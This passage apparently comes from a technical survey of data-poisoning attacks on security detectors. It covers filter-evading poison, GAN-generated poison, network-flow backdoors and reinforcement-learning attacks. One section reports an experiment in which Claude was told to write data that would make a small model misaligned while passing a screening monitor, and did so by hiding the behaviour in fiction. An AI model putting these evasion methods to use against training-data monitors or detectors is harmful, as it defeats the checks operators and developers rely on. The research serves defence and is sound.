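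*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that weighs damage to the model against the risk of detection. It targets regression models, which predict a number, such as the remaining life of an engine part, instead of a label. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. The researchers argue that an attacker often does better by poisoning more records and changing each one less. Industrial sensors tend to come from a few suppliers and share the same weaknesses, so an attacker who can compromise one can often compromise many with little extra effort.

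Carnerero-Cano and colleagues did not tailor their attack to any defence, but it got past the existing ones they tested. In some cases the defended model performed worse than an unprotected one. The researchers point out that most of these defences require the operator to know what share of the data is poisoned, which is rarely possible. They accept that an attack designed around a specific defence could do more damage. But their result means that keeping the defence secret is weak protection against a patient attacker who can make many small changes.

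### Designing poison around known filters

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports the most thorough test of poisoning by an attacker who knows the defence. The defence was data sanitisation, which removes suspicious records before training. The defender scored every training record for how unusual it looked, discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and trained a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker could add poisoned records equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 messages added to 4,137 in the Enron collection of spam and legitimate email.

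They tested five filters:

- The L2 filter removes records far from the average of their class.
- The slab filter also measures distance from the class average, but only along the line that joins the averages of the two classes.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the records that this model fits worst.
- The SVD filter works much like the PCA detector on Abilene, and removes records that lie far outside the main directions of variation.
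- The k-NN filter removes records that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker's problem is the two-level optimisation from the start of the report, with the added condition that all the poisoned records, P, must lie inside A, the set of records that the filter accepts. This condition is difficult to handle because the defender fits the filter to the clean and poisoned data together, so A depends on P. Koh and colleagues dealt with this dependence differently for different filters.

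The accepted region A hardly moves for the L2 and slab filters, because poison amounting to 3% of the data cannot shift the class averages far. The attacker can therefore work out A from clean data and keep every poisoned record inside it.

Other filters are more sensitive to a few records, and the attacker can exploit this by putting the poison in tight clusters. Six copies of the same strange email each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the k-NN filter does not flag them. The team proved that clustering does not make the poison less powerful against two common kinds of linear classifier. If the accepted region for each class has no dents or holes, an attacker can use copies of just two poisoned records, one per class, to produce any model that many different poisoned records could produce. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to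 each copy.

Evading the loss filter required a different method, because the filter depends on the trained model, which the attack is meant to change. The attacker first chooses a target model that makes many errors on new data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poisoned records that lead training to produce this model and that the model fits well. If the attack works, the poisoned records no longer stand out, because the filter judges them using the corrupted model.

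The best attack raised the error rate on Enron from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB, a collection of film reviews, from 12% to 29%. These are the results against whichever of the five filters worked best, since the attacker did not know which one the defender would use and had to get past them all. None of the older attacks the team tried got past the filters, so a defender who had tested only those would have thought the filters sufficient.

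But the attacks' success depended heavily on the data. One of the new attacks raised the error only from 1% to 8% on images of dogs and fish, and had no appreciable effect on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang had earlier shown mathematically that, at such low poisoning rates, no attack could do much damage on these two image sets if the defender used both the L2 and slab filters. So a simple filter can withstand an attacker who knows all about it. The team suspects that email and film reviews are easier to attack because they have more features and their classes are harder to separate, but it leaves the question open.

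The attacker in these experiments knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. To see how much knowing the training procedure mattered, Koh and colleagues gave the attacker wrong information about it. When the defender used a different loss function than the attacker expected, or stopped training after a single pass through the data, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter now removed much of the damage. This makes sense because the attacker had designed the poison to evade a loss filter based on a different model. A defender may therefore gain more from keeping the training procedure secret when the filter depends on the trained model than when it measures only distances between records.

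Computing power was not much of an obstacle. The fastest of the three attack methods needed 27 seconds to find poison that raised the Enron error to 17%, and the slowest took almost five hours. For a data set of this size, an attacker who learned that the defender had changed filters could design new poison in under a minute.

Security telemetry would be harder to attack in this way. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts that did not have to match any readable message, and the attacker could choose their labels. Someone poisoning a network detector often has neither freedom. When the team allowed the attacker to change only labels, the attack became much weaker. The experiments also used models whose training has a single best solution. Neural networks can end up with different parameters each time they are trained, and Koh and colleagues did not know whether their attacks would work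 on them.

They also did not expect a more sophisticated filter to solve the problem. One could train a generative model to recognise realistic records, but they note that even a perfect model of ordinary data would not always prevent an attacker from skewing the data's statistics. For example, an attacker can shift the running mean by adding a surplus of ordinary high values, as well as by adding a few extreme ones.

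### Why answers are scarce

Attackers who do not know the defence have to learn about it from its responses. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) distinguish "adapted" attacks, which people configure in advance with knowledge of the defence, from "self-adaptive" ones. A shorter version for a 2024 IEEE workshop, *On Adaptive Decision-Based Attacks and Defenses*, defines self-adaptive attacks as those that "adaptively control their parameters and evasive actions together" in response to the model and its defences. This definition covers feedback attacks, and relearning attacks if the attacker retrains on the new responses.

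Both papers study evasion, mostly of image classifiers. The attacker repeatedly submits slightly altered images, sees only the classifier's final decision, and looks for the smallest alteration that changes it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues compare the attacker's options to knobs. The attacker can adapt by inventing a new knob or by finding the best settings for the existing ones. One defence they discuss, Blacklight, rejects images that are too similar to earlier submissions. Rotating the images slightly is a new knob that makes submissions look less alike while hardly affecting the classifier. But rotation also interferes with the search, so the attacker has to adjust the two together. In the running-mean example, the distance from m is one knob and the number of sources is another.

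An earlier attack called OARS defeated Blacklight by using its rejections as feedback. Blacklight could stop telling the sender about rejections, but the workshop paper warns that an attacker could still find a way to detect them. In the longer study, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues got past Blacklight without the rejection signal. They also built a defence that OARS could not defeat. Hiding verdicts can therefore stop a particular attack, but information may still leak.

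Poisoning gives the attacker much less useful feedback than evasion does. The workshop paper describes the usual practice of freezing a classifier once engineers have validated it, so that its answer to one attempt still holds for the next. A detector that relearns from telemetry keeps changing, partly because of the attacker's own records. The poisoner most wants to know whether the training had the intended effect, but can see this only after retraining. By then, an answer from a month ago may describe a detector that is no longer in use.

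The number of answers needed also grows quickly with the number of things the attacker does not know, because each yes or no can at best halve the remaining possibilities. Five answers were enough for one limit, but ten unrelated limits would take fifty, which is almost a year at one answer a week. Answers can also be unreliable. A connection may fail because of an overloaded server rather than the detector, and a harmful record may pass because nobody looked at the alarm. If one answer in five is wrong, repeating each of the five tests five times and using the majority result would take 25 weeks, and there would still be about a one-in-four chance that at least one of those results is wrong.

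Answers can also expose the attacker. The halving search triggered two alarms, at 2.25 and 2.06. A more cautious attacker could start at 0.1 and go up by 0.1 at a time, which would trigger only one alarm but take 21 answers. The extra caution adds almost no time if answers are instant, but stretches the search from five weeks to nearly five months if they come weekly.

Sending more records solves this problem only if the attacker can see the verdict on each one. If so, 29 records spaced 0.1 apart will locate the limit in a single round. A service that shows a verdict for every uploaded file is close to this case, while a company's internal network monitor, which reports only to its own analysts, is much further from it. How often an operator retrains the detector therefore matters less than how much an outsider can learn from each round.

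### Practising against a copy

An attacker who has a copy of the defence can avoid most of these difficulties, because they can test against it as often as they like, see the results immediately, and set off its alarms without alerting anyone. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave Claude, the company's language model, this advantage. They told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers did not want. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those that Anthropic uses to screen real training data, and Claude could practise against that monitor.

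Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the unwanted behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers made the contest one-sided to find weaknesses that human testers might miss. The experiment shows that a screen can reject many attempts and still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the company never deployed the resulting models, so the experiment does not show that such data would get through the whole of a real training process.

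In a 2024 workshop paper, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues described inventing new knobs, as opposed to tuning existing ones, as something only humans could do so far. But an automated search found a new kind of disguise, which wraps bad behaviour in a story. Attackers may soon be able to automate invention as well as tuning.

Telemetry differs from this setting. Claude could write whatever fiction it liked, but a flow record has a fixed set of fields, which leaves far less room for disguise. Claude also wrote the data used to train the small model, whereas someone poisoning telemetry usually supplies a small share of the records and has to outweigh the clean ones. Finally, the target was a language model, which can pick up a general tendency from stories, while a detector learns a much narrower task.

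The largest difference is access to the defence. Balcells Obeso and colleagues gave Claude the monitor it had to pass. An attacker might buy the same security product as the victim, but an anomaly detector's limits depend on the traffic it has learned from. A purchased copy of the running-mean detector would reveal the updating rule and perhaps the default value of r, but not the victim's current m or whether the operator had changed r since installation.

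## Generative models that make poisoned records look real

An attacker without a copy of the victim's filter can train a substitute, such as the discriminator in a GAN. But an ordinary GAN trains its generator only to produce records that resemble real data, and a poisoner also needs those records to harm the detector trained on them.

The running-mean detector shows how an attacker can give up some resemblance to clean records in exchange for some damage. Suppose clean records lie evenly between −3 and 3 and the attacker sends a tenth of all arrivals. Exact copies of clean records leave the mean at 0. But if the attacker sends only values spread evenly between 0 and 3, the mean settles at about 0.28, and the detector accepts the harmful record at 3.2. Clean traffic also produces all of those values, so no single poisoned record looks odd. The attack shows only in the surplus of positive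 records, which are now 55% of arrivals instead of half. A perfect discriminator that saw clean and poisoned records in equal numbers would assign a poisoned record a one-in-three chance of being clean, compared with one in two for an exact copy.

### Three networks and one weight

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built this exchange into the training of the GAN. Their method, pGAN, uses three networks. The generator G turns random numbers into poisoned records with a label the attacker chooses, such as "harmless". The discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that a record x with that label is real. The third network, a classifier C, stands in for the victim's detector and trains on a set of records in which a fraction λ are poisoned and the rest are real.

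Training adjusts D and C to raise the following quantity, and G to lower it:

α V + (1 − α) W

V = average of log D(x) over real records + average of log(1 − D(x)) over poisoned records

W = −[(1 − λ) × average Loss(x) over real records + λ × average Loss(x) over poisoned records]

V is high when the discriminator separates real records from poisoned ones, and W is high when the stand-in classifier fits its training data well. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much each counts. At α = 1, only resemblance to the real data matters and pGAN becomes an ordinary GAN, while at α = 0, nothing keeps the generated records similar to the real data.

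The generator can influence only the terms that contain poisoned records. In the variant that the researchers used in practice, training steers it towards records with a high value of

α log D(x) + (1 − α) Loss(x)

The table shows this score for three invented network transfers, all labelled harmless. A loss of 0.1 means the stand-in gives that label a probability of 90%. A loss of 1 corresponds to 37%, and a loss of 3 to 5%.

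| Transfer | D(x) | Loss(x) | Score at α = 0.8 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backup | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.53 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Borderline transfer | 0.3 | 1 | −0.76 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Obvious data theft | 0.01 | 3 | −3.08 | −0.80 | 1.48 |

At α = 0.8 the ordinary backup scores highest, at 0.5 the borderline transfer, and at 0.2 the obvious theft.

The pGAN generator's score is high when it produces records that are hard for the stand-in to fit. This is only a proxy for the retrained detector's errors, which an attacker who solves the two-level problem measures directly. Using the proxy saves a great deal of computing. Attacks based on the two-level problem were too slow for deep networks and large training sets, whereas a trained generator can produce any number of records with almost no further computation.

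But the shortcut may make the poison easier to find. The loss filter that Koh and colleagues tested removes records that the model fits poorly, which are the kind that pGAN tends to generate. The filter in the pGAN experiments measured only distance from real examples.

pGAN is hard to train. Like other GANs, it is prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces near-copies of a few records. Its discriminator never falls to chance accuracy, because useful poison has to differ from real data, so engineers can't use that common sign of a GAN's progress. If the share λ is small, the stand-in hardly reacts to the poison, and the generator learns little beyond how to satisfy the discriminator. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore recommend a large λ during training, even for an attacker who plans to inject only a small share of poison.

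The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes DeepPoison, an image attack that uses one generator and two discriminators. One discriminator controls how much the poisoned images differ from real ones, and the other imitates the target model so that the attacker can see the poison's effect.

### What the weight does to two clouds of points

To show the effect of α, Muñoz-González and colleagues drew 500 points from each of two overlapping bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions in the plane and labelled one set green and the other blue. The stand-in classifier was logistic regression, which here separates the colours with a straight line. The poisoned points had the green label.

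At α = 1 the poisoned points lay on top of the green cloud, as they would with an ordinary GAN. As α fell, they moved towards the region where the clouds overlap. At α = 0.2 most were still close enough to real green points that they would not look like outliers. At α = 0 they landed far from the overlap rather than between the clouds. This happened because the classifier was a logistic regression, whose loss keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the line. A classifier with a curved boundary would give very different results.

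The researchers then trained a fresh classifier on 40 real points and 8 poisoned ones. The distant poison from α = 0 shifted the dividing line a lot, but poison generated with any weight on resemblance hardly moved it. They attributed this to the simplicity of the problem, which has two features, little overlap and a stable classifier. The example shows how α changes the appearance of poison, but it is not evidence that well-disguised poison does much harm.

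### Digits and shoes

The evidence of harm comes from tests on images. The main tests used neural networks and two pairs of similar classes: the handwritten digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST. The poisoned images were labelled "5" or "ankle boot". The defender used 500 trusted images of each class to set up a nearest-neighbour filter, and trained the classifier on another 500 of each after filtering.

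The attack did the most damage at α = 0.1, where poisoning 40% of the training set raised the classifier's error on the digits from 2.5% to more than 12%. The poison replaced only real 5s, so at that rate 400 of the 500 training images labelled "5" were artificial. The shoes were harder to poison, although the clean classifier made more mistakes on them (4.75%).

The researchers set the filter to keep 95% of real images, and it rejected about 5% of them, but for every α of 0.1 or more it rejected a smaller share of the poison. Filtering therefore slightly raised the share of poison in the training set. The same happened when they set the filter to keep 90%. The generator produces mostly typical shapes and few rare ones, so its output contains fewer oddities than real handwriting does. Many of the poisoned digits were 5s with some strokes of a 3, and many of the shoes looked like high-top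 sneakers or low boots, which are hard to classify even when they are real.

A second experiment used all ten digits and 10,000 training images, and aimed only to make the classifier mistake 3s for 5s. When poisoned images made up 4% of the data, the rate of that mistake rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. This is much closer to what someone attacking a security detector would want, because it produces one useful mistake with few visible side effects. However, 400 poisoned images is still a large number compared with the roughly 1,000 real examples of each digit.

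Muñoz-González and colleagues also compared pGAN with a cautious form of label flipping, which relabels the real images closest to the other class. On the digits 3 and 5, pGAN did more damage and pushed errors in one direction, whereas label flipping increased them in both. With poison fixed at 20%, the gap between the clean and poisoned classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images, even though the number of poisoned images also grew tenfold. It may therefore be hard to reduce the overall accuracy of detectors that train on millions of records. The researchers note that large training sets offer less protection against targeted attacks and backdoors, and Spelter and colleagues' success in planting backdoors with ten records in a million supports this.

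These results assume an attacker who knows the training data, the features, the model and its loss function, can change every feature, and sets the labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues call such knowledge unrealistic in most practical cases and assume it to find the worst case. A substitute model can make up for some missing knowledge. Control of the labels is harder to replace, because much of the damage comes from images that look partly like a 3 but are labelled "5". If an independent labeller had labelled those images "3", they would have been correct training examples.

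### Why telemetry is harder to fake than an image

A generator can get a few hundred pixels of a digit slightly wrong and still produce an image. Flow records leave less room for error because their fields depend on one another. For example, the 340-megabyte transfer from the file server needs at least about 233,000 packets, because a packet on an ordinary network carries at most about 1,460 bytes of content. A generator that chose the size and packet count separately might pair 340 megabytes with 12 packets, values that are both common in real logs but impossible in the same connection.

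Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity*, a review of GANs in cyber defence, that a sample can look realistic and still be functionally impossible. Artificial traffic has to follow its protocol, artificial programs have to run, and artificial readings from a plant have to obey the laws of physics. A discriminator can learn such rules from examples, but only approximately. If a generator's byte counts are usually right to within a few percent, its records may pass the discriminator and still fail an exact check that a defender can do with one line of arithmetic.

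Records also depend on the records around them. A web connection often follows a lookup of the site's address, and a dropped connection often leads to a second attempt. *STAN* (2020), a paper on generating artificial network traffic, compares several simpler methods by the dependencies they can represent. The simplest treats every field of every record as independent. The two GANs in the comparison, one built for traffic flows and one for general tables, can learn how the fields within a record relate to each other, but they treat each record as independent of the rest. A stream of such records could contain responses to requests that no machine had sent.

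*Architectural Selection Framework for Synthetic Network Traffic* (2024) describes GANs as the dominant way to make realistic artificial tables. It also lists their drawbacks: unstable training, mode collapse, sensitivity to design choices, and substantial computing requirements for large network data sets.

The inverse-feature mapping problem can tightly limit an attacker who targets malware detectors. In the doctoral thesis *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, Severi (2024) planted backdoors in detectors trained on EMBER, a public data set that describes each Windows program by more than 2,000 features. An attacker who had to produce working programs could control only 17 of those features. Severi also ran a random sample of 100 altered programs, both harmless and malicious, in an analysis environment to check whether they still behaved the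 same way.

### Backdoors made of real connections

*Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) is the most careful attempt to respect these limits on network data. Its attacker wants a backdoor that makes harmful traffic pass as harmless, but cannot alter the labels or the training procedure. The attacker can add connections, which must be valid traffic, but cannot change or remove anyone else's.

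The detectors in the study classified summaries of traffic rather than single connections. For each internal machine, software reduced the connections in each 30-second window to counts, totals, minimums and maximums. The attacker therefore cannot write the training record, and can only run connections that, added to the machine's other traffic, push the summary to the desired values. Roughly, the attack identifies the features that most affect the verdict, finds a run of real connections in the attacker's own traffic that gives those features distinctive values, and replays that run on a machine whose traffic the operator will label as harmless. This requires the attacker to already have software running somewhere on the network without the operator's knowledge.

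The main tests used CTU-13, a public collection that includes about nine million connections from a university network with the Neris botnet active on it. The detectors trained on the first two of three recording periods, and the attacker's sample of traffic came from 15% of the third. With 0.1% of the training records poisoned, the backdoor hid up to 70% of harmful test records from gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. With 1% poisoned, the best variant hid 95%. A neural network trained on the same summaries was more resistant, but the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time with the full set of trigger connections. Accuracy on clean traffic barely changed, with an average drop in F1 score below 0.037.

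Changing how the traffic was described made much more difference than changing the model. When an autoencoder compressed blocks of 100 connections into learned features, and a neural network classified those features, the success rate fell to 7% with 1% of the records poisoned. It reached only 41% with 5% poisoned and 63% with 10% poisoned, even though the trigger now occupied half of each block. The researchers had expected some drop in success because the autoencoder learns to reproduce traffic in general and does not use labels.

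Severi and colleagues saw similar trends on a second botnet dataset and on two tasks unrelated to attacks, in which the classifier distinguished video traffic from file transfers or from chat. Both of these tasks had little data, and in the chat task 0.1% of the training set was a single record.

Attackers may not need to query the victim's detector at all. For finding the important features, simple decision trees trained on the attacker's own sample worked as well on average as a method that required many queries, and somewhat better on the Neris data. Limiting queries therefore does little against this attack, as long as the attacker can collect similar traffic.

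To make the trigger less conspicuous, the researchers added a generative model, and they chose a Bayesian network instead of a GAN. A Bayesian network draws the fields of a record one after another, each with probabilities that depend on certain earlier fields, called its parents. The probability of a whole record is the product of these steps:

P(record) = product over all fields of P(field | its parents)

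Given a port, for example, the model draws a service that real traffic uses on that port. It draws a number of packets and then adds up a plausible number of bytes for each one, so it will not pair 340 megabytes with 12 packets. The fields that carry the trigger keep their values, and the model fills in the rest to resemble ordinary traffic. Severi and colleagues preferred this model to a GAN because anyone can inspect its assumed dependences and because it needs less computing, which helps when the logs are large and have many fields. But people have to decide most of the dependences themselves, because finding the best network automatically is a very hard computing problem. The researchers also left out some real associations to keep the model manageable.

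The generated triggers needed fewer connections than the copied ones and worked about as well. They succeeded against the neural network more than 70% of the time, whereas trimming the copied trigger instead cut its success rate to about 40%. An off-the-shelf anomaly detector, trained on a clean tenth of the data, found almost none of the poison, with F1 scores below 0.02 for every kind of trigger. The poisoned training set also differed less from the clean one than the original training data differed from the test data. This is weaker evidence that the poison was well disguised, because only 1% of the records were poisoned and the two training sets were therefore mostly the same traffic.

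Severi and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian network could generate connections that are impossible under TCP, which requires the two sides to exchange certain messages in a certain order. They suggest checking each generated connection against a formal model of the protocol and discarding the invalid ones, but leave this to later work. The tests used recorded public data, so nobody had to send the generated connections over a network. Triggers copied from real traffic are more likely to be valid, although even they can fail when two linked connections fall into different time windows.

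### Blurred images and a test for sameness

In federated learning the server never sees the participants' data, so a GAN has to produce data that damage the shared model while the update computed from them looks normal. *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents both such an attack, VagueGAN, which first appeared in 2023, and a defence against it.

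VagueGAN produces deliberately poor images. A malicious participant trains it on local data, stops before the output becomes sharp, and replaces all its real images with vague and noisy versions under the original labels. A factor κ between 0 and 1 is supposed to control how vague they are. The objective is that of an ordinary GAN with D(x) replaced by (1 + κ)D(x):

average of log[(1 + κ)D(x)] over real images + average of log[1 − (1 + κ)D(x)] over generated images

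The theory behind κ is flawed. Sun and colleagues derive that, at the optimum, the probability density of the generated data is (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) times that of the real data everywhere. At κ = 0.2 that ratio is two-thirds, which is impossible because both densities must add up to 1. Substituting D′ for (1 + κ)D turns their objective back into the ordinary one, whose ideal solution is a perfect copy of the real data for any κ. In the experiments, a larger κ did make the attack stronger and easier to detect, but this effect must come from training in practice, where the networks never reach the ideal solution.

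Sun and colleagues tested the attack on five image datasets, with 60 participants who held similar data. The table shows the shared model's accuracy when 20% of the participants were malicious.

| Data set | No attack | Label flipping | VagueGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.7% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.0% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.3% | 73.9% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.7% | 49.3% | 42.4% |
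| Mini-ImageNet | 49.3% | 44.6% | 35.2% |

On the three easier datasets, VagueGAN did little more damage than label flipping, which in those tests changed the labels of only one class. On Mini-ImageNet it did much more damage than label flipping, but adding heavy random noise to the images also brought accuracy down to 39.8%.

VagueGAN's main advantage was that it was harder to detect than label flipping. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST with 20 participants, four of them malicious, a common defence that looks for outlying updates caught an average of 3.5 attackers when they flipped labels but only 0.6 when they used VagueGAN.

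The defence that Sun and colleagues propose relies instead on the fact that participants who keep training on the output of one GAN send updates that are too much alike. The server follows each participant over 80 rounds, reduces every submitted model to a point in the plane, and computes the centre of the participant's points and their average distance from it. It compares both values with those of a participant it fully trusts, which may be the server itself, and of others that behave like it. In the published example, the centres of the VagueGAN users looked normal, but their average distances lay between 0.9 and 1.4, compared with 3.3 to 8.3 for the honest participants. The defence found 3.9 of the four attackers on average and brought accuracy back to 87.9%, almost the level without an attack.

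The gap is wide, but it depends on the attacker using the same GAN throughout. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail against an attacker who varies the settings, and they did not test one. Their detection test also gave all participants similar data. Data from ten companies with separate networks would differ far more, and a small office with very regular traffic might send unusually uniform updates without being malicious.

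*PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) uses a GAN for a targeted attack on shared models that inspect industrial images. The attacker wants these models to label images of one class, such as corrosion, as another. To do this, the attacker makes a small change to the usual GAN training by giving the discriminator real corrosion images under the wrong label. The discriminator learns to treat this combination as genuine. The generator therefore learns to produce corrosion-like images whenever it receives that label, so the poisoned images are already mislabelled when they are generated.

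The tests covered steel surfaces, power-line equipment and material textures. When 40% of the 20 participants were malicious, the attack succeeded in an average of 83.97% of cases, and overall accuracy fell by 8.87 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 83.97% as the margin over competing attacks, but the results section gives a margin of 15.57 to 30.8 points. None of the three competing attacks used a GAN, so the comparison does not show whether PoiCGAN improves on VagueGAN or pGAN.

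Liu and colleagues also tested the attack against three defences, each on a different data set. It still succeeded 56.5% to 75% of the time, compared with 8.7% to 55% for the competing attacks. Some of these percentages rest on very few images. Those for the power-line data are consistent with a class of 23 test images, in which case 56.5% would be 13 images. The 40% share of malicious participants is also large, equivalent to four companies in a group of ten working for the attacker.

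One of their findings is relevant to the choice of α in pGAN. On the texture data, longer training made the poisoned images more realistic, and the success rate first rose and then fell. Very blurred images did not show enough of the source class for the shared model to learn the false link. Very sharp ones were practically real images with a false label, and Liu and colleagues think these conflicted too strongly with the honest participants' data. An attacker could find the most effective level of realism only by experiment.

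### What the generator has adapted to

A pGAN generator's attack is fixed once training ends. During training, the generator adapts to the attacker's sample of real data, the stand-in classifier and the discriminator. It adapts to the victim's filter only if the attacker has a copy to train against.

How well the disguise works against a filter depends on what the filter measures. The nearest-neighbour filter compares each record with trusted real ones, which is close to the discriminator's task, and pGAN's poison got past it. The defence by Sun and colleagues measures how much a participant's updates vary over many rounds. A generator cannot learn to imitate that variation from a discriminator that judges one image at a time, and the participants using VagueGAN stood out. An exact check of protocol rules or a limit on the number of records from one source would also test something the discriminator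 never learned.

The traffic sample the attacker trains on matters as much as the filter. A generator trained on traffic from a company whose servers send 300 megabytes a night will produce transfers of about that size, which would be three times the usual amount at a company whose servers send 100. Severi and colleagues gave their attacker access to traffic from the victim's own network, which an outsider would struggle to obtain.

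If the defender changes the filter, the attacker would have to retrain the generator, and training against a deployed filter is harder than training against a GAN's discriminator. A GAN learns quickly because the training procedure has access to the discriminator network's internals, so it can calculate which small change to each field would make a record look more real. The attacker can learn at most whether a deployed filter accepted a record, and often can't learn even that.

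It is still uncertain how much of this applies to security data, because the experiments with pGAN, VagueGAN and PoiCGAN all used images. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) remarked that generative models had come to dominate research on poisoning but intrusion detectors had received less attention. More has been published on GANs as a defensive tool, but none of the 289 publications up to June 2026 that Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues reviewed showed a system to be effective in sustained operation. For network flows, the best-documented attack reached high success rates without a GAN, by copying real connections or using a Bayesian network. An attacker who poisons telemetry may therefore gain more from a good sample of the victim's traffic and a machine inside the network than from a better generator.

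## Reinforcement learning that plans poisoning over time

A generative model can make a poisoned record look ordinary, but it does not help the attacker decide when to send the record or what to send next. Reinforcement learning can help with these decisions because it accounts for each action's later effects as well as its immediate ones.

### Poisoning as a decision process

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a model that updates itself after every record. They describe the attack as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form of a reinforcement learning problem. It has four parts:

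- The state is the model's current parameters together with the clean record z that has just arrived.
- The action is the altered record a that the attacker passes to the model in place of z.
- The transition is the model's update from a, followed by the random arrival of the next clean record.
- The cost of the round is λ × (distance from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from z to a).

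The weight λ sets how much the goal matters compared with the changes. The goal might be a particular target model, any model far from a good one, or a backdoor. The attacker looks for the policy with the lowest expected total:

cost₀ + γ cost₁ + γ² cost₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. A more patient attacker has a γ closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 rounds away counts for 37% of the same cost today, and a cost of 1 in every round adds up to a discounted total of 100.

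A running mean shows why a patient attacker accepts large penalties at first. Suppose the mean starts at 0 and moves one hundredth of the way towards each new record. All clean records are at 0, and the attacker, who can alter every record, wants the mean to be near 1. The attacker's penalty in each round is ten times the squared distance between the updated mean and 1, plus the square of the change to the record. There is no filter, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

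| Attacker | First change | Where the mean settles | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Greedy: minimises the cost of each round | 0.1 | 0.09 | 908 |
| Planner: minimises the total cost | 2.5 | 0.83 | 371 |

Changing the first record from 0 to 1 would add 1 to the attacker's loss and move the mean by 0.01, which would reduce the loss in that round by only 0.2. The greedy attacker therefore makes a much smaller change. But most of the shift in the mean persists, and the reductions over all later rounds add up to about 10. The planner takes these later reductions into account and starts with a change of 2.5. For the first 11 rounds its loss is higher than that of an attacker who does nothing, but it eventually falls to about 1 per round instead of 10.

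Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a slightly larger example. Their victim was a clustering model that keeps two centres and moves them towards the records it receives. The centres started at −2 and +2, and clean data would have moved them to −1 and +1. The attacker wanted them at −3 and +3. Over 500 rounds, the cumulative cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 with a greedy one. Reinforcement learning reduced it to 1,267. An attacker who knew all future records would have reached 1,256, so the learned policy achieved more than 99% of the possible reduction.

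The researchers trained the policy using two neural networks. The actor maps each state to an altered record, and the critic estimates the total future cost of that choice. Training adjusts the actor towards choices with lower estimates. The researchers also tried a method without a learned policy, which plans many rounds ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. This method did equally well in the example, with a cost of 1,265.

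The team then ran ten tests on real data, five with the clustering model and five with logistic regression. The data covered subjects such as banknotes, tumours, seeds, sonar signals and handwritten digits, but not computer security. In all ten tests, the greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack. Repeated planning matched perfect foresight in the seven tests where it could look 80 rounds ahead, and the learned policy did nearly as well in most of them. In the other three, planning was so slow that the researchers limited it to 20 rounds ahead, and the learned policy did better than planning. The patient attackers again did worse than the others at first, most clearly in the first 50 of the 300 rounds, and better later.

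Few people poisoning telemetry would have the powers these attackers had. They saw the model's exact parameters, knew how it updated and could alter every record, whereas attackers in most experiments on security data control at most a few percent. There was also no filter to reject the large early changes.

The researchers trained the policy once, before the attack, on 1,000 clean records. During the attack it responded to the state of the model in every round, but the policy itself stayed fixed. This makes it a feedback attack, not a relearning one. Such a policy can fail badly against a new defence. Suppose the operator in the running-mean example adds a filter that rejects any record more than 2 away from the mean. The filter rejects the planner's first record, at 2.5, so the mean stays at 0, and the next clean record is also at 0. The policy then receives the same input as before and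 outputs 2.5 again, so the attack makes no progress however long it lasts. An attacker who knew about the filter could start at 2 and lose almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by having only an estimate of the clean data. The limit is proportional to ε, the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. But at γ = 0.99 the limit is useful only if ε is below about 0.01, because above that it exceeds the highest total cost possible for any attacker. Evidence that a rough estimate is enough therefore comes much more from the experiments than from the theorem.

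### How much planning an attacker needs

The greedy attacker is a weak baseline for reinforcement learning. In the running-mean example, an attacker who changes every record to 1, with no feedback or planning, incurs a penalty of 430. A greedy attacker who multiplies the damage in each round by 30 incurs 376, almost as low as the planner's 371. The multiplier approximates the effect of the damage persisting in later rounds.

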